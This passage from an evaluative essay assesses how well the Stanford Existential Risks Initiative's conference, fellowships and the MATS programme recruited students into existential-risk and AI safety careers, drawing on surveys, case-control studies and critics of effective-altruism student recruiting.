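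Even if nobody who skipped the survey stayed in the field, about 36% of all alumni from those four cohorts did, and the true figure is probably a good deal higher. This doesn't measure how many would have entered the field without MATS. Many scholars had already taken a course on the subject and passed a difficult selection process. When Rocket and colleagues asked the summer 2023 cohort what they would otherwise have done, common answers were a job at a technology company, independent study and independent research.

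### How much of this can SERI claim?

Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, is the best example in SERI's favour. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, took part in MATS in winter 2022–23 and wrote that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", because it let the founders get to know one another's work before committing to anything. But SERI can be credited with Apollo only if nobody else would have started a similar programme in time. That's possible, but Hubinger was willing to teach, the Cambridge course was producing candidates and Open Philanthropy was willing to pay.

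SERI deserves less credit for each later MATS cohort. The 2024 response rate implies that about 157 people had gone through the first four programmes, so roughly 70% of everyone MATS has trained came after it separated from SERI. For summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied and MATS made around 120 offers, using language models for some of the early screening. The 2021 trial contributed something to these fellows' careers, but the people who ran, taught and funded the programme they attended contributed more.

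The conference's connection to MATS is even less direct. It might have helped SERI's young organisers earn Open Philanthropy's trust, which would have made MATS easier to fund seven months later. But Open Philanthropy had already made its largest grant to SERI in January 2021, three months before the first conference.

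## What evidence is there that it worked, and what are the objections?

The organisers' main estimate of how many careers they had changed comes from Jeyapragasan's August 2021 post. Jeyapragasan wrote that Stanford EA had by then taken about ten people from knowing little about effective altruism to being "super dedicated" to careers guided by it, and had improved the contacts, motivation and knowledge of at least five others who were already dedicated.

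These numbers cover everything the group did, including discussion courses, shared meals, career planning and SERI. Jeyapragasan listed the conference as a separate achievement and gave only the size of its audience. Jeyapragasan also guessed that perhaps half of the group's most committed members would not have become so committed without it. If that held for the ten, the group changed the plans of about five people. That is still a good result for a student club, but the person who ran the club did the counting, and counted changes in plans rather than jobs taken.

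A list of what the ten did next would help, but Stanford EA's unfinished alumni page names only two people. Felipe Calero Forero went on to research AI policy at GovAI and RAND, focusing on controlling the computing power that AI needs. Jeyapragasan set up AI safety programmes at MIT and Harvard and now works on strengthening democracy at the company Civitech.

There is even less evidence that the conference itself worked. SERI does not appear to have published a survey of attendees or any follow-up on what they did afterwards. Other organisers in the field publish feedback. For example, *Review of EA Global Bay Area 2024 (Global Catastrophic Risks)* summarises survey responses from 184 of the 820 people at that conference.

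### What the summer fellows said

The best data on SERI's students come from the fellowship. In 2022 SERI and two similar programmes, CHERI in Switzerland and CERI in Cambridge, England, gave their fellows the same questionnaires at the start, middle and end of the summer. Of the 78 participants, 68 answered at least once and 50 completed the final questionnaire. The organisers could match only 25 of those 50 to an answer from the start, because fellows had to reproduce an anonymous code each time and some didn't manage it.

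For the most useful question, fellows estimated the probability that they would spend at least five years in a job closely related to reducing existential risk. Their average estimate started near 0.8 and did not measurably rise.

If SERI's 33 fellows were typical and judged their own chances correctly, then at the start of the summer about 26 of them could expect to have a career in existential risk (33 × 0.8 = 26.4), and at the end the number would still be about 26. By this measure the fellowship added nobody. Yet anyone who looked the fellows up ten years later would find most of them working on existential risk and might well call the programme a success. MATS's figure for alumni working in the field has the same weakness.

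The fellowship may still have been useful. Fellows who start at 0.8 have little room to go up, and with 25 matched answers a modest rise would be easy to miss. Answers to the question also wouldn't change if the fellowship led someone to start work at 24 instead of 27, adding three years of work, or made them a better researcher. Some fellows might have lost interest over the summer without it, but there was no comparison group to test this.

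Another problem is that fellows filled in the first questionnaire after they had found the subject, applied and been accepted. If the conference had persuaded some of them to work on existential risk, that would already be part of the 0.8.

Fellows also said that if the programmes had turned them down, they would most likely have done an internship outside EA and existential risk, done research or studied on their own, done nothing related to their careers, or taken an EA job unrelated to existential risk. So the programmes probably gave many of them a more relevant summer than they would otherwise have had.

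How much the participants learned is less clear. On average they rated their gain in research skill at 5.7 out of 10, where 5 meant the same gain as from an academic internship of equal length. But they felt no more comfortable than before about taking on a big research project, and a few felt much less comfortable, perhaps because they had found out how hard research is.

Networking was among the things fellows valued most, along with learning to do research and becoming stronger candidates for academic jobs. Fully remote fellows finished with about four people in their programme whom they would feel comfortable asking for a career favour, such as an introduction, compared with about ten for fellows who had spent at least some of the time together. Remote fellows also expected to stay in touch with two others, compared with about five for the rest. CHERI required only a week and a weekend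 in person, which seems to have been enough to get most of the benefit.

Almost two thirds of SERI's fellows that year were remote. If participants made four useful contacts in ten weeks of a remote programme, attendees of the two online conferences probably made fewer in two days of video calls, although they had many more people to meet.

### Would newcomers have gained more?

The University of Chicago's fellowship that summer had a very different result. About two thirds of its fellows were new to effective altruism and existential risk. One of the organisers reported a "dramatic increase" in how important these newcomers thought the work was, and many now wrote that they intended to do it when they hadn't before. The Chicago team used its own questionnaire and gave no figures, so the two results are hard to compare directly.

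CHERI had deliberately accepted some applicants who knew less about the subject. Its founder, Naomi Nederlof, described these as high-risk, high-reward choices. Someone already committed would probably get into a similar programme anyway, so accepting a less committed applicant might make more difference. CHERI's fellows started out less sure of an existential risk career than fellows in the other programmes, and their answers changed more, in both directions. Four became much less likely to pursue such a career, while the largest increase in any programme was also at CHERI.

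In a hypothetical example, one programme raises 20 newcomers' probability of working in the field from 0.1 to 0.3. It adds four expected careers, although on average only six of the 20 end up in the field. A second programme picks 33 people whose probability is already 0.8 and does not change it. About 26 of them end up in the field, but the programme adds no careers. A funder that counts alumni in the field would choose the second programme.

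*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) provides some evidence that newcomers are easier to persuade. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a short talk at Harvard in March 2026 on the danger of superhuman AI, and then Greg Kestin, a physicist there, challenged him with counterarguments. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same questions before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause human extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, the average rise was 12 percentage points and nobody's estimate fell. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

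Kestin and Soares measured opinions on the same evening as the talk, and one of them was the speaker. Only four of the 89 people were undergraduates. Changing an opinion is also far from choosing a career. But the result fits Chicago's experience, and it suggests that an event like the Stanford conference would have changed the most minds among people who knew little about existential risk. In 2022, in one of its two notices, SERI asked undergraduates to know the subject well already.

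### Can a single event change a career?

Jeyapragasan preferred recurring programmes because of experience with Stanford EA. For a few years the group ran weekly discussions and occasional talks without gaining any new committed members. Once it was running its small-group course, one to three participants became highly engaged organisers each quarter.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, replied that one-off talks "can be powerful" if organisers follow them up with personal conversations or get people into a longer course. Todd had found many good people that way. Todd thought the talk should reach as many people as possible and leave the rest to the longer programme. An organiser who gets publicity, logistics or follow-up wrong loses most of the value. Jeyapragasan agreed, and already offered a personal conversation to anyone interested after the group's introductory talks. But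 organisers could follow up mainly with the few people who seemed most promising.

By Todd's standard, the first Stanford conference did very well on reach, with over 1,000 people from more than 50 countries. Its follow-up is more doubtful. Spending half an hour with every attendee would have taken 500 hours, far too much for a small student team, though meeting only the 50 most promising would have taken 25. In 2022, SERI offered this kind of follow-up by making mentorship available to selected attendees, but there is no public record of how many people received it.

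The closest thing to a controlled test of a conference is Fodor and Tidmarsh's *Case control survey of EAGx attendees*, which compared people who went to an EA conference in Melbourne in September 2023 with people on the movement's Australian mailing list and in its online groups who did not go. They asked both groups the same questions around the time of the conference and again about six months later, and 78 people answered both times. The questions covered their EA friends, events, donations, volunteering, job applications and views on which problems matter most.

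Of 20 numerical measures, only donations changed differently for attendees and non-attendees, probably because some non-attendees gave once a year, in the first period. For most of the other measures, Fodor and Tidmarsh could rule out effects larger than about 20%. They had helped to organise the conference, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

The study is decent evidence that a weekend conference doesn't do much for a typical attendee, but much weaker evidence about rare cases. The final sample covered only about 15% of attendees. If the conference had transformed three careers, there would be about a 60% chance that none of the three was in the sample (0.85³ ≈ 0.61). The team that evaluates these conferences replied that its best guess was that most people change little and a few change a great deal. It didn't expect a study like this one to find those few.

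Six months may also be too short for a follow-up to detect the effects. Angelina Li volunteered at an EA conference in Boston in 2017, where an organiser made a note that Li had done well. Five years later the organiser got in touch about a job, and Li credits that note with changing the course of a whole career. A follow-up survey in 2018 would have missed this. But such stories come from the people for whom it worked out, and we can't tell from them how many conferences it takes to produce one.

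In a survey of people in effective altruism about what had influenced their ability to have an impact, 42% of those who chose anything chose personal contact with other members, 23% chose the main EA conferences and 18% chose local groups. This fits Todd's view fairly well, since people spend much of their time at those conferences meeting one another. People who had drifted away from the movement were presumably much less likely to answer the survey.

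### The case for funding SERI anyway

Founders Pledge recommended SERI to donors without evidence of this kind. It considered it "plausible" that SERI could persuade students to spend all or part of their careers on existential risk, and that some would become leading scholars or policymakers. A gift might make a large difference because SERI was young, and SERI had the prestige of Stanford and CISAC. The speakers at the first conference were evidence that SERI could attract important people.

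The recommendation also included two benefits that don't depend on counting students. Administrators at top universities copy one another, so a successful initiative at Stanford could lead to others elsewhere. And a prestigious postdoctoral position might make it easier for young academics to work on applied problems that others in their disciplines look down on.

Jeyapragasan wrote that SERI had inspired the initiative at Cambridge and another planned for Harvard and MIT. SERI may have had more effect through these initiatives than through anything it did for its own students, though people at Cambridge might have started something similar anyway.

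Founders Pledge admitted that SERI's effects would be slow, spread out and hard to measure, and that SERI would be only one of many influences on a student's career. Its assessment is not really an independent second opinion, because it relied on background research by Open Philanthropy, which was SERI's main funder and had made unrelated grants to Founders Pledge. With more money, SERI would have hired a postdoctoral researcher and paid part of Edwards's salary, so the appeal was not for the conference.

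### Objections to what happened at Stanford

The best-known criticism of SERI came from a Washington Post report in July 2023, which the Anchorage Daily News reprinted. It described rich technology donors recruiting students at elite universities to put rogue AI ahead of other threats. Open Philanthropy alone had spent nearly half a billion dollars on developing talent for this, and a new fellowship could pay undergraduate group leaders as much as $80,000 a year. Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's work on ethical AI, said "the conversation is just hijacked", drawing attention away from harms AI was already causing.

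Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, replied that those harms also deserved a strong response and had the same root cause, which was AI systems that don't behave as their programmers intended. The foundation had concentrated on the more speculative risks because few others would. Levine compared this focus to its work on pandemics before COVID-19.

Open Philanthropy didn't require SERI's leaders to agree with it. Edwards told the newspaper that climate change was a bigger threat than rogue AI, and that AI would not take over the computers it needed to end humanity because there would be "too many humans in the loop" for another 20 or 30 years. Luby was more persuaded by the AI arguments. But Edwards had no tenured post at Stanford and depended on grants and gifts. Donors could influence SERI by choosing which activities to fund, without telling anyone what to think.

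The 2022 survey gives some idea of what students took from such programmes. Fellows at all three mostly ranked AI as the greatest existential risk at the start, and climate change fell further down their lists by the end. The survey can't show whether they learned that climate change is unlikely to end humanity or picked up the opinions of the people around them.

Edwards also complained about where students got their ideas. Writers on the online forums revised their work in response to comments, a bit like peer review, but without experts to check it. Edwards called this an "alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out". Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a similar point about the whole field, which built its own institutions and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its faults. SERI's later conferences, with academic papers and published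 proceedings, partly answer this objection. By contrast, Gabriel Mukobi, who founded the student group Stanford AI Alignment, at first planned to "funnel" the most promising students towards the field and to avoid approaching "unaligned AI professors".

A more personal objection concerns Stanford EA's social life. Jeyapragasan advised other groups to set up group chats and a daily lunch, and recommended living together, while warning that it wasn't always a good idea. Todd worried that this could lead to romantic trouble, leave people with no life apart from their work and make them lose their friends outside the movement. Jeyapragasan answered that students normally live with friends and that the benefits usually outweighed the drawbacks. Todd was mainly worried about people who lived only with other members when EA was already their main activity outside their studies, which seems a sensible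 distinction. These concerns don't apply to someone who only watched a conference online for two days.

### Objections to recruiting students in general

Student groups still recruit in much the same way. *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (34th Street Magazine, April 2026) described the first meeting of the University of Pennsylvania's revived EA club, with cheap pizza and talk of career plans. The most detailed criticism of these groups' methods comes from someone who ran one.

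Dave Banerjee's *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023) is about Columbia, not Stanford. Three months after getting involved, Banerjee flew to San Francisco for an EA conference and then a retreat. Almost everyone there said that AI safety was the most important problem, and there was no time to read the counterarguments. Banerjee went home convinced and became president of the Columbia group during the months it took to "sober up".

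As president, Banerjee led an introductory course and asked participants at the end which problem was most pressing. One said climate change, two said global health, and two with no background in AI said AI safety. Banerjee encouraged those two to apply for conferences and advanced courses but did not follow up with the other three. A group that does this every term will fill up with people who agree about AI, even if no argument has changed anyone's mind. Banerjee suspected that such selection mattered more than persuasion by group leaders. *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* makes the same argument about the movement as a whole.

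Hawking (2022), in *Bad omens in current community building*, worried that groups that try to engage as many newcomers as possible can drive away the thoughtful people they need most. Organisers' outcome counts, like the ten at Stanford, don't include anybody who was put off.

MacAskill replied sympathetically to Banerjee and said he had also felt social pressure to hold certain beliefs. Local groups find it much easier to count new AI safety researchers than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions. MacAskill also said that leading researchers were often less certain than the movement's mood suggested, and proposed that AI safety should become a separate movement. The head of university groups at the Centre for Effective Altruism defended retreats, saying that students rarely get time to think about big questions or meet people who have acted on their own answers. Her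 team already turned down organisers who agreed with EA ideas without understanding the arguments, and it wanted students to keep ties to other communities they could go back to.

Banerjee also objected to paying organisers, most of whom were well off and would have done the work anyway. The Centre replied that pay lets some students drop a part-time job, though it had stopped paying by default and was considering ending its stipends.

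By 2023 Jeyapragasan, too, preferred to recruit for AI safety separately. Jeyapragasan's *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* (2023) reports that at MIT, AI safety programmes got about five times as many applications as EA programmes with similar publicity. They also attracted around two dozen students with prizes from international competitions or serious research experience, very few of whom had taken part in the EA programmes. Graduate students and professors were also more interested in AI safety than in EA. This is evidence against using a general existential risk conference to find AI researchers, at least at a technical university. Jeyapragasan added that the AI groups were too new to know whether these students would stay.

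Some recruits might end up making AI more powerful instead of safer. Commenters on *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* said they knew people who had gone through AI safety programmes, couldn't find or didn't want a safety job, and went to work on AI capabilities. MATS participants apparently joked about having to do the same. One commenter guessed that university groups produced about one capabilities researcher for every 20 safety researchers, but didn't put much trust in the number, and another thought the true share was higher. Jeyapragasan thought so many people were already excited about AI that a few more capabilities researchers would do little extra harm. That excitement also had a downside for recruiters, because students were now hearing about the risks of AI without them.
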